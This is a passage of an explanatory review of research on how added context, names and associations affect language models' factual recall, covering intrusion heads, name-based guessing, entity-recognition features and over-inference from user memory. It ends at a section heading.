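An association may matter less when the prompt contains real evidence about the person. Abdullah X (2026, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*) asked eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to estimate social status from Chilean surnames alone. Seven gave surnames associated with the elite significantly more high-status points than common ones, by up to 62 points out of 100 in Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid that were identical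 except for these surnames, each with four kinds of relevant evidence. In five models, including Gemini and Claude, the surname made practically no difference. The results for the other three were too imprecise or too close to the cut-off to rule out a small effect.

A surname belongs to the applicant, so this did not test whether facts about one person leak into what the model says about another. It does suggest that, as a precaution, a prompt that mentions several people should state the relevant facts about the person in question, so that the model doesn't fill them in from the others.

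## An unrelated sentence: "Computers are useful" before a question about Germany

Putting the unrelated sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1 points. The example comes from *The Intrusion Pathway*, a November 2026 paper that compares the effects of different kinds of text on the same question.

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Kind of text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
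|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Gives the answer | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Same relation, another country | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | Random word | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | Unrelated sentence | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Longer unrelated sentence | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | False statement | −2.6 |

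The longer sentence about computers lowers the probability of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement does, even though it doesn't mention a rival capital such as Munich. Mentioning Honda changed the model's answer about a film's language by making "Japanese" more likely. Here, the context doesn't make any rival answer more likely, so something else must be weakening the right one.

### How much the right answer loses

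Germany is a fairly extreme example. The researchers measured average losses over a set of facts in five open base models, using either a short unrelated sentence or a Wikipedia passage of about 100 tokens. They excluded passages that mentioned the subject, the answer or words close in meaning to the answer.

| Model | Change in the right answer's logit: short / long | Change in its lead over the strongest rival: short / long |
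|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 / −1.88 | −0.28 / −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 / −1.57 | −0.11 / −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 / −0.48 | +0.33 / −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 / −1.23 | −0.53 / −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 / −1.72 | −0.32 / −1.26 |

The change in the right answer's lead over its strongest rival matters more for what the model answers. In Llama, the short sentence lowered the rival's score almost as much as the right answer's, so the lead shrank by only 0.28. The long passage reduced the lead by 1.20, which cuts the odds of the right answer against that rival by about 70%. The model would still name a well-known capital correctly, but it might get a fact with a narrow lead wrong.

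Making the unrelated text longer than about 50 tokens did no further damage. Moving it to the middle or end of the question also made little difference.

An ordinary unrelated sentence may do much less harm than these figures suggest. In their study of contextual entrainment, Kukreja and colleagues found that sentences such as "The water is warm" changed the right answer's logit by only −0.06 to +0.40, depending on the model. For Pythia-6.9B, which both papers tested, the average change was +0.38 in their paper and −0.53 in the later one. The later experiments seem to have used whichever short sentence did the most harm for each question. Choosing sentences at random gave the same pattern inside the models but a smaller loss.

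The unrelated word itself gained 2.1 to 4.7 points in the earlier experiments. But Pythia-6.9B still scored the right answer 8.9 points higher on average, so it would hardly ever answer "warm".

### The information about Germany survives

The unrelated sentence appears to leave enrichment, the early step in which the vector for "Germany" accumulates information about the country, largely intact. To test whether disrupted enrichment could explain the effect, the researchers measured how strongly the MLP layers' output at the last token of a subject's name favours that subject's attributes over another subject's. All five models showed this preference, and adding unrelated text left it practically unchanged.

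The models also still relied on the MLP output at the name. Cancelling it in the early layers lowered the right answer's logit by 3.1 to 5.5 points without a prefix and by 3.1 to 4.6 points with an unrelated one. That output contains more than the measured attributes, so this test cannot show that every detail about Germany survives.

The Honda experiment supported the same conclusion. Both results fit the idea that the false statements in Paraselli and colleagues' study weakened enrichment because they were about the entity in the question. But nobody seems to have compared context about the entity with unrelated context in the same model using the same measure.

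The MLP layers also enrich the unrelated words. At "Computers", their output favours words associated with computers. The final position therefore has access to information about both Germany and computers.

### Copying is not what hurts "Berlin"

Some attention heads carry the unrelated words to the final position, which the researchers call *parroting*. When they kept a head's attention fixed and swapped the content at one position for that of another word, the head's output moved towards the new word. When they removed the repeated word that an induction head would need as a cue, the copying heads kept 7 to 26% of their effect, compared with at most 4% for induction heads. Most, but not all, of the copying therefore depended on the cue.

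Stopping these heads from copying barely changes the right answer's logit. When the researchers deleted everything that eight copying heads brought from an unrelated prefix, the logit changed by −0.02 to +0.08 in the four models tested.

The attention heads that search the context for an answer also attend little to the unrelated text. In each model, ten such heads in the middle layers gave 19 to 27% of their attention to a correct answer in a matching sentence, such as "Berlin" in a sentence about Germany's capital, and about 1% to unrelated filler.

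Something in the middle layers still changes, however. The researchers replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the layers, at the final position only, with its output for the question alone. In four of the models, this recovered 41 to 90% of the logit the right answer had lost. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short sentence had instead raised the right answer's logit, and after the long passage the replacement recovered nothing.

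Blocking the same heads from attending to the prefix raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. Most of the interference must therefore reach these heads indirectly, presumably through the words of the question. Those words come after the prefix, so the prefix can alter their vectors in earlier layers.

Replacing the outputs also removes much of the benefit of useful context. When the sentence before the question stated the answer, the replacement removed 45 to 87% of the gain in four models and 33% in Qwen.

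### Intrusion heads

To find a more precise target, the researchers gave every attention head an *intrusion score*:

intrusion(h) = average of [ a × max(0, D₀ − D₁) ]

Here a is the share of head h's attention from the final position that goes to the unrelated text. D₀ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit when the prompt contains only the question, and D₁ is its contribution when the unrelated text comes first. Suppose a head contributes 0.9 to the logit for "Berlin" without the sentence about computers and 0.4 with it, and 40% of its attention goes to that sentence. Its score for that prompt is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.2. A head that strongly promotes "computers" but contributes as much to "Berlin" as before scores zero.

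*Intrusion heads* are the heads with the highest scores. The researchers split what these heads take in by whether it came from the unrelated text or from elsewhere. The table shows how a short unrelated prefix changed the combined direct contributions of 20 intrusion heads in each model.

| Model | Right answer: from the prefix / from elsewhere | Words in the prefix: from the prefix / from elsewhere |
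|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 / −0.06 | +0.15 / +0.14 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.01 / −0.06 | +0.09 / +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.07 / −0.32 | +2.19 / +0.13 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00 / −0.66 | +1.51 / +0.70 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.04 / −2.91 | +5.22 / +1.86 |

"Berlin" loses because the same heads now contribute less from the rest of the prompt. The word "Computers" itself contributes almost nothing against "Berlin". In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, most of the drop comes from the words for the subject and the relation. In the other three models, the largest drop comes from the final position's own vector.

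In the invented Colosseum example, a paragraph about Madrid added 4 points to the rival answer, "Spain", and left "Italy" at 6. An unrelated sentence would instead lower "Italy" to perhaps 5 and leave "Spain" unchanged. If the model then made a mistake, it would probably give whichever country it had already ranked second. This kind of error would be hard to trace because nothing in the answer would relate to the sentence about computers.

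Much of the effect could come from having any extra text before the question, rather than from the content of the unrelated sentence. When the researchers compared the sentence with neutral filler of the same length, the intrusion heads still promoted the words in the prefix, but much of the right answer's loss disappeared. A clear loss remained only for the long passages in Qwen and GPT-2 XL.

Intrusion heads also account for more of the loss in some models than in others. In Llama, the right answer's logit fell by 1.45, while these heads' direct contribution to it fell by 0.06. The heads can also affect the answer through later layers. Restoring the outputs that the 20 highest-scoring heads produce without a prefix recovered 24% of the loss from a short prefix in Llama, 18% in Mistral, 58% in Pythia and 93% in GPT-2 XL. Doing the same for random sets of heads recovered 2 to 5%.

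Llama's top 20 intrusion heads and its 36 entrainment heads don't overlap, but this is weak evidence that the two groups are distinct, because the overlap expected by chance is only 0.7 heads. Their positions are stronger evidence, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

### Masking ten heads

As a practical remedy, *The Intrusion Pathway* stops about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of a model's heads, from attending to the context. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a blocked head gives more weight to everything else. If it had given 40% of its attention to the context, its other contributions grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Blocking therefore removes the copied words and strengthens what the head takes from the question. The paper excludes heads that retrieve answers from useful context,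 and selects the ten using only factual questions.

On four other tasks, the mask recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to the added text. Two of the tasks consist of arithmetic word problems with irrelevant details, one of questions about Wikipedia passages, and one of questions about medical abstracts. With eight irrelevant paragraphs, for example, Llama's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions fell from 68% to 18%, and the mask raised it to 47%. Masking the top 20 heads without excluding the useful ones recovered only about 30% of the lost accuracy.

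The 57% may be slightly too high. It includes 63% for the medical questions, but the paper's appendix gives 45% when it compares all the interventions under the same conditions.

A second intervention recovered 97.6%. For every word the model generates, it replaces the whole vector at the final position with the vector from a run without the irrelevant text. In three of the four models, the replacement happens at layer 30 of 32, when little of the computation remains, so it comes close to supplying the clean run's answer directly. The result shows that the damage can be undone at that position, but the method requires a clean run, which can only be produced by someone who already knows which text to remove.

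Masking doesn't require a clean run, but someone still has to mark which part of the prompt is context. Masking a helpful sentence does little harm when it appears alone, but when a prompt contained both a helpful and an unrelated sentence, masking both lowered the probability of the right answer in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

All four tasks also depend heavily on information in the prompt, so the 57% is weak evidence about stored facts. On factual questions, the ten-head mask raised the right answer's logit in Llama by only 0.009 after a short prefix and 0.015 after a long one, compared with average losses of 1.45 and 1.88 respectively.

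### Larger models

Unrelated text can also harm larger models, although the evidence comes from general tasks. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added random documents to 11 tests of reasoning, document use, tool use and alignment. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9%, gpt-oss-120b's by 15% and the full DeepSeek-R1's by 25%. The average for an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 fell by 64%, but this figure is misleading because the averages are harmonic means, which give great weight to very low scores. More than half of that drop came from one tool-use test, where the score fell from 10.2 to 1.7.

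The test closest to recall was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that come without source documents. Adding a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 72.0 and gpt-oss-120b's from 78.2 to 75.3. These questions require reasoning as well as knowledge, so the drop could come from worse recall, worse reasoning or both.

*Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that when a model had memorised text word for word, unrelated context made the memorised continuation less likely, about as likely or more likely, depending on the model. Relevant context often reduced its likelihood further, especially when the model had seen only a short opening. If a model continued a passage with high confidence, it tended to still reproduce that passage in every context, much as it would a fact with a large lead.

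### A stored fact that one wording cannot reach

If the information about Germany is still available at the word "Germany", changing only the final position might restore a missing answer. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) did this with invented facts, which allowed exact control over how a model had learned each one.

They trained two copies of Pythia-410M on 1,000 invented capitals, one using only statements such as "The capital of A is B" and the other also using four more forms, including "Capital of A: B." They then trained both copies on identical statements of 1,000 new capitals. When the prompt was "The capital of X is", both gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. When it was "- Capital of X:", the copy first trained only on statements scored 0.0% and the other scored 97.7%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new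 facts did not help.

Jang and colleagues then took the final position's vector from a prompt that worked and put it into the prompt that failed. At an early layer of the copy trained only on statements, this had the following effects:

| Source of the copied vector | Right answers to "- Capital of X:" |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.0% |
| "The capital of X is", same country | 96.3% |
| "The capital of X is", another country | 95.1% |
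| "The currency of X is" | 94.6% |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4% |
| Random vector | 0.0% |

A vector from a question about another country cannot contain the right capital, so the model must have retrieved the capital from what it had stored about X. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect at any layer tested. The failure therefore came from the state the prompt produced just before the answer.

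Much of the transfer's effect comes from ending with "is" instead of a colon. Changing the prompt to "- Capital of X is" gave 94.8% without any intervention. But the final word doesn't explain everything, because two layers later the vector from the sentence about the weather restored only 2%, while vectors from prompts that named a country still restored at least 70%.

Unrelated text did not cause this kind of failure. With a 30-token unrelated passage in front, the prompts that had worked still worked, and "- Capital of X:" still scored 0.0%. This fits the idea that unrelated text usually just shrinks the right answer's lead, whereas the wrong wording can prevent retrieval.

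The result may apply mainly to facts that a model has learned from one kind of sentence. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, and it already answered 60% of the list-style prompts without help. Calderon and colleagues found that rephrasing had no significant effect for real Wikipedia facts, perhaps because those facts appeared in many forms in their models' training data.

Popularity mattered more. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6% in the second. Most models also had more trouble recalling a subject from its attribute than an attribute from its subject, but they could pick the right answer from a list equally well in both directions. Here too, the models had stored the connection but could not always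 recall the answer.

### Reaching a fact through a story

In ordinary writing, a question often refers back to something mentioned earlier. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) compared direct questions with short stories about the same facts. To test recall of Germany's capital, for example, a story might have Alex arrive in Germany and head to the country's political capital, followed by a question about which city Alex goes to. The researchers call this *contextually mediated recall*. The prompt still includes the country's name, but the model has to connect the question to it.

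They tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 1,742 facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The stories generally lowered accuracy, most consistently for native languages, capitals and company headquarters. In Arabic, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on people's native languages fell from 90.0% to 77.7%. Accuracy on questions about continents hardly changed, possibly because there are so few continents.

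For English, Liu and colleagues also counted the facts that a model gave correctly when asked directly but missed in the story. Of 336 capitals, Llama-3.1-8B missed 13 in this way and Gemma-3-12B missed 43, even though nothing in the story suggests a different city.

Larger models generally did better, but Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version missed more of these capitals than its 1-billion-parameter version, which missed 30. The story can also help. Qwen3-4B missed 10 capitals in the story that it had named when asked directly, but it got about 13 others right only in the story.

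The test itself may have caused some of the misses. "Political capital" is ambiguous for a country such as the Netherlands, where the government sits outside the official capital. The scoring also required the expected answer to come first, so a model that began with "Alex goes to" would fail even if it then named the right city. A fairer test would ask the direct question after the same story, which would show whether the story or the less direct question makes the fact harder to retrieve.

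## A person's name, field or community in place of facts about the person

When a language model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may be recalling where the children's author was born, or it may be guessing from a name that sounds Swedish. Both give the right answer, so we can't distinguish them by asking the question without added context, which is the usual test for stored knowledge.

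In the earlier cases, the misleading text was separate from the question, so researchers could remove it and ask again. They can also remove mentions of a person's employer or a conference the person attended, but they have to keep the name.

### Guessing from a name

In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT for the native language of French-speaking actors and got answers that mostly matched the sound of the names. They then replaced each name with a vector for the actor, which they had trained on Wikipedia's text and links.

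| Actor | BERT's answer from the name | Answer from the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Jean Marais | French | French |
| Daniel Ceccaldi | Italian | French |
| Orane Demazis | Albanian | French |
| Sylvia Lopez | Spanish | French |
| Annick Alane | English | French |

When BERT received both the vector and the name, it predicted "French" for everyone except Lopez. Her name led it to a wrong answer, even though the vector alone had produced the right one.

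Poerner and colleagues measured how much names help by removing the easy questions from a standard test of factual knowledge. Their first filter dropped questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. For the second, they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name is common in, and dropped the question if the right answer was among its top three answers. The smaller version of BERT scored 29.2% on the full test, 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both.

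Most of that drop comes from cases like the Apple Watch. But the filter for people's names affected only seven relations, and the score averages over all relations, so the 2.1-point drop understates the filter's effect on questions about people. For example, the filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages. The remaining questions don't seem to have been inherently harder, because the version with vectors in place of names lost less than a point.

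A model can also link a person's name to a place because the two often appear together in text, regardless of how the name sounds. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) give the example of Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu but whose name appears with Chicago more often than with any other place in their illustration. They estimated how much such counts influence 32 BERT-type models in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*.

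If an answer appeared with the subject more often than any other answer did, that made BERT's smaller version about 18.5 percentage points more likely to give it. The increase was 12.4 points for the answer that appeared most often with the wording of the question, and only 3.0 points for an answer whose exact sentence the model had seen in training. In some of the prompts, such as "Paris is not the capital of", the answer that appears most often with the subject is wrong. These estimates come from existing models and text counts, because retraining the models on altered text would have been too expensive. They assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the counts and the answers.

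Obama's name suggests Chicago because he lived and worked there, but Chicago is the answer to a different question. Guessing it is more like guessing from a person's community than from a Swedish-sounding name.

### Four routes to an answer

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) turned these observations into a method for sorting a model's answers by how it probably reached them. They call it PrISM and describe it, with the Lindgren example, in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* It distinguishes four scenarios:

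| Scenario | How PrISM finds examples |
|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or a number |
| Guesswork | The answer is of the right type, such as a city, but reaches the model's top three for too few rewordings of the question |
| Heuristics recall | The model is consistent about an invented person, and one known shortcut explains the answer |
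| Exact fact recall | The answer is consistent and correct, the subject is well known, and no shortcut explains the answer |

An answer counts as consistent if it is in the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. A model can take a shortcut by using an answer contained in the subject's name, relying on an association with a person's name, or giving the answer that the question's wording favours whoever it is about. A model that says "London" after "was born in" for almost anyone is taking the third shortcut. Saynova and colleagues judged how well known a subject was by its Wikipedia page views in 2019.

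In PrISM, the Lindgren case can't count as exact recall if the model associates either of her names with Sweden, and it can't count as heuristics recall because she is a real person. The method excludes such mixed cases to get clean examples of each kind.

Mixed cases are common in earlier research. GPT-2 XL correctly answers 1,209 prompts in CounterFact, the dataset used in much of the early work on recall. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on shortcuts and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. The three-step account of recall may therefore partly describe guessing.

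They tested this by repeating two standard experiments on each scenario separately, in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. Blocking the final position's attention to different words in GPT-2 XL reduced the probability of the answer by these amounts:

| Scenario | Name blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

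Exact recall depends mainly on the name, while guesswork depends somewhat more on the rest of the sentence. Blocking the name made almost no difference to heuristics recall. That is surprising for guesses based on names, but this group also includes answers like "London", which don't need the name. The pooled result is therefore weak evidence about name-based guesses alone.

In the other experiment, Saynova and colleagues scrambled the subject and then restored one internal value at a time. Only exact recall showed a clear peak in the effect of restoration in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name, where earlier researchers had located stored facts. In guesswork, the late layers at the final position mattered most. But the average over an equal mix of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork also showed the middle-layer peak. A set of correct answers can therefore look like retrieval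 from memory even if the model retrieved only a third of them.

Some of the contrast may reflect differences in confidence, because exact recall tends to come with higher probabilities and the results changed when the researchers analyzed high- and low-probability answers separately. The experiments also don't test whether a name can override a stored fact, because the people in the heuristics group don't exist and the model has no stored facts about them. Showing override would require a real person with a misleading name, such as Ceccaldi, and a model shown to have stored the fact that he was French.

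### The wrong paper by Andrej Karpathy

A chat model that lacks a fact can also decline to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this. They used circuit tracing, which replaces the MLP layers with a substitute made of *features*, each of which tends to become active for one recognisable concept.

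The first test used an invented name, Michael Batkin. Asked to continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku answered "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a group of "can't answer" features seems to be on by default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. If the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers activate and suppress the refusal, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

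Changing these features by hand mostly had the expected effects. Activating the "known" features for Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to work. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

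The same circuit helps explain a wrong answer about a real person. Haiku was asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". This is one of the most famous papers in the field, but Karpathy did not co-write it. When the question was about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, Haiku's response was that it could not confidently name a paper.

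Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. Activating them for Batson made Haiku invent an answer.

A familiar name can lead a model to answer a question even when the name isn't enough to retrieve the correct answer. Haiku has associations with Karpathy, and these appear to be enough to weaken the refusal, but it still has to produce a title. In the additive picture, the question raises the scores of papers and the name raises the scores of everything connected with deep learning, so a famous deep-learning paper gets a higher score from both.

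The first half of this explanation has better support than the second. The interventions concerned Haiku's failure to refuse, not its choice of title, so the role of Karpathy's field is a plausible guess. One could test it by replacing the deep learning features with those for another field and checking whether the title changes to match.

Haiku may also have stored the title of a paper that Karpathy did write. Lindsey and colleagues assume it had not, but they don't report asking about his papers in other ways, and models often store facts that they can't produce when asked directly. If Haiku could complete one of his titles from its first words, it would have given the famous paper in place of a title it had stored.

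### How a model registers a familiar name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in open models. They studied two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B with *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal vector into a small number of active features. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

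Some features were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four types. One of the features for unknown subjects responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan", and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" but not to the real "Yellow Submarine". The most general features appeared in the middle layers.

Strengthening the unknown-subject feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-subject feature reduced refusals only slightly, but could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were smaller in the other two models.

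These features also affect recall. Some later attention heads, which normally extract facts from a name, attend to it more when the subject is known. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature reduced that attention even for famous names. If unfamiliar names around a well-known person's name activated this feature, they could both encourage a refusal and weaken retrieval. Ferrando and colleagues changed the feature directly, so whether ordinary context can activate it this way is an open question.

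A model can have an internal signal that separates known from unknown people without using it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet of 2,520 answers about athletes, including 42 who don't exist, only two were refusals and one was hedged. The link between an unfamiliar name and a refusal, which Haiku and Gemma have, is missing or very weak in Bielik.

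Famous and invented athletes are the two easy extremes. Karpathy's case is in between, because the model is familiar with the person but not with the requested fact. Ferrando and colleagues discarded subjects the model knew only a little about, and the model may know only two facts about a subject they labeled "known".

### Well-known groups and unknown members

Many people belong to a group that a model knows much better than it knows them. Li and Shi (2026) measured this in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They asked 36 models what they knew about 4,685 people and things, giving each person's name with a short description of their role, employer and field. A model scored only if it added a specific, correct fact that one could not work out from the description. These are the average shares of models that did so:

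| Group | Share of models that recognised a member |
|---|---|
| Contributors listed on the GPT-5 system card | 9% |
| Authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 10% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Originators of named machine-learning methods | 65% |

A model could easily write a fluent paragraph about an engineer on the GPT-5 list by describing OpenAI. Li and Shi's scores don't show how often this happened, because a refusal, a repetition of the description and a wrong biography all score zero. The models were also explicitly allowed to answer "unknown".

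For 11 people who had created a well-known tool or method, Li and Shi compared a description of the person's role with one that also named the creation. Naming the creation barely changed recognition (−0.01 on average). An earlier scoring rule had shown an improvement, but only because the models repeated the added clause. Mentioning someone's work can therefore make an answer look better informed even when the model has recalled nothing more about the person.

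This seems to conflict with the earlier finding in *Thinking to Recall* that listing related facts helps a model remember. But one clause may help less than a list, and 11 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### From three facts to a whole person

Some assistants now keep a memory of their users, which gives them a few facts about someone they have no stored knowledge of. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested what models add to such facts. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented users who each reveal three things, typically an occupation and one or two hobbies. Twelve models performed six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home.

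Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users by whether each one restated what the user had said, extended it by one reasonable step, rested on a stereotype or had no basis. The last two categories count as *over-inference*. A human independently labelled 400 of the claims and agreed with the model 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inferred.

The share of claims that were over-inferred ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. On average, 31.1% of claims had no basis and 10.5% rested on a stereotype, so an occupation or hobby explains only a minority of the additions.

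Stereotypes still had a measurable influence. A third of the users fitted common expectations, like a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and a third went against them, like a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for the first group and 37.0% for the second, and it was higher for the first group in all 12 models. Perhaps models have less of a familiar profile to fill in when a user's facts are an unusual combination. A claim without support counts as over-inference even if it happens to match the user's full profile, so these percentages are not error rates.

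The task mattered more than the type of user. Models over-inferred 57.8% of their claims when describing a home but 27.0% when choosing a gift, for which a stated hobby is often enough. Home descriptions also had the highest share of stereotypes, at 19.8% of claims. In letters of recommendation, only 7.8% of claims were stereotypes but 40.4% had no basis, probably because these letters are expected to list achievements. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models directly what they could infer about a user, the judge rejected fewer than 5% of the inferences.

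All of this is gap filling, since the users are invented. But a guess that an assistant saves becomes part of the context for later answers. In a small trial with two users, GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 18 inferred attributes after the first round of conversation to 125 after the eighth. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" for one user and kept that entry after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to preserve earlier entries, which must explain some of the growth.

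### When the group is good evidence

Guessing from a group is sensible when nothing better is available. If most people with Italian names in a model's training text were born in Italy, an Italian city is a reasonable guess for the birthplace of a stranger with an Italian name. Elazar and colleagues make this point with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was born in Rome. They object to such a guess only if the training text contained the person's birthplace, because the model should then have learned it and should not need to guess from similar names.

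Context about a person is also necessary when several people share a name. Li and Shi include a role, employer and field in every question because "Wei Zhang" alone could refer to many people. When the question adds "a professor of mathematics at MIT", the affiliation determines which Wei Zhang it is about, and a model that ignored it would make more mistakes.

Models don't always pick the right entity for a shared name, even when the prompt specifies which one is meant. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tested names shared by companies and animals or fruits, such as Apple, after checking that the models knew both meanings. When the prompt said "company Apple" and asked for the founding year, the models failed for about 10% of the names. The test didn't include two *people* with the same name, where the meanings are closer together and a word like "company" can't distinguish them.

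### Two similar scientists

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test of override involving people. They paired scientists with very similar careers. For each pair, they wrote a short biography that fitted both scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose between the two names. Separate questions checked whether it knew the deciding fact about each scientist.

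The table gives the percentage of wrong choices among all 2,925 questions and among those for which the model had answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Little or no reasoning: all / both facts known | More reasoning: all / both facts known |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 / 34.5 | 10.6 / 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 / 19.0 | 6.2 / 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 / 7.9 | 10.3 / 6.2 |
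| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 / 2.0 | 3.1 / 2.6 |

The models made some errors even when they knew both facts, and more reasoning reduced errors in three of the four. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%, so the models could compare the two people when given the facts. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

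All the models chose wrongly less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a preference for famous names does not explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suspect that associations with particular institutions, awards, roles or fields led the models to choose the wrong person, but they did not vary any of these. The deciding fact could also be hard for the models to use. In the example Hu and colleagues give, the model is told that a physicist did *not* formulate special relativity and has to choose between Fermi and Einstein, and models often handle "not" badly. Choosing between two people is also a different task from recalling one fact about each, so these errors don't meet the strict definition of override.

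### Changing the venue and keeping the person

We found no published test that changes a person's venue, employer or community, keeps the person the same, and checks what the model has stored. The study of Chilean surnames changed the applicant's name, and MirageBench changed the whole user.

Such a test could use a cue that doesn't affect the right answer. A new employer is a poor choice for a question about someone's job, because the person may have moved since the model's training. Giving a talk in Tokyo, by contrast, can't change where someone was born. The test would need people whose birthplace the model gives correctly in several wordings, none of them born in Japan, and a matching set of invented people. Each name would appear with the sentence about Tokyo and with a neutral sentence of similar length. Then

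cue effect = share answering "Japan" after the Tokyo sentence − share answering "Japan" after the neutral one

This effect measures override for the known people and gap filling for the invented ones. Suppose the model places 6 of 200 known people in Japan after the Tokyo sentence and 1 after the neutral one, while for 200 invented people the numbers are 80 and 10. The cue would have overridden 2.5% of the stored facts and filled 35% of the gaps. Pooling the two groups would give 18.75%, which measures neither override nor gap filling.

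Word order could help show how the override happens. In "Speaking in Tokyo was Maria Silva, who was born in", the city comes before the name and can alter what the model gathers at the name. In "Maria Silva, who spoke in Tokyo, was born in", the city comes too late to do that. If Tokyo misled the model more than neutral wording in the same position, but only in the first sentence, it would probably be weakening the retrieval of Silva's birthplace. If the effect were equal in both sentences, the model would more likely be retrieving the birthplace normally but giving "Japan" a higher score.

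## A common association against a rarer fact: the "famous singer in North Korea"

When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a language model answered with Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. The distraction was in the question itself, with no misleading sentence before it, because "North Korea" is strongly associated with Kim and the word "singer", which rules him out, had too little effect.

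*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a common association outweighs the part of a question that calls for a rarer answer. In the additive picture, this happens because "North Korea" adds many points to Kim, while "singer" spreads its points over thousands of singers, few of whom get many from "North Korea".

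The example doesn't show that the model had stored the name of any North Korean singer, so the model may have been filling a gap in its knowledge rather than overriding a stored fact.

### The law and its three ratios

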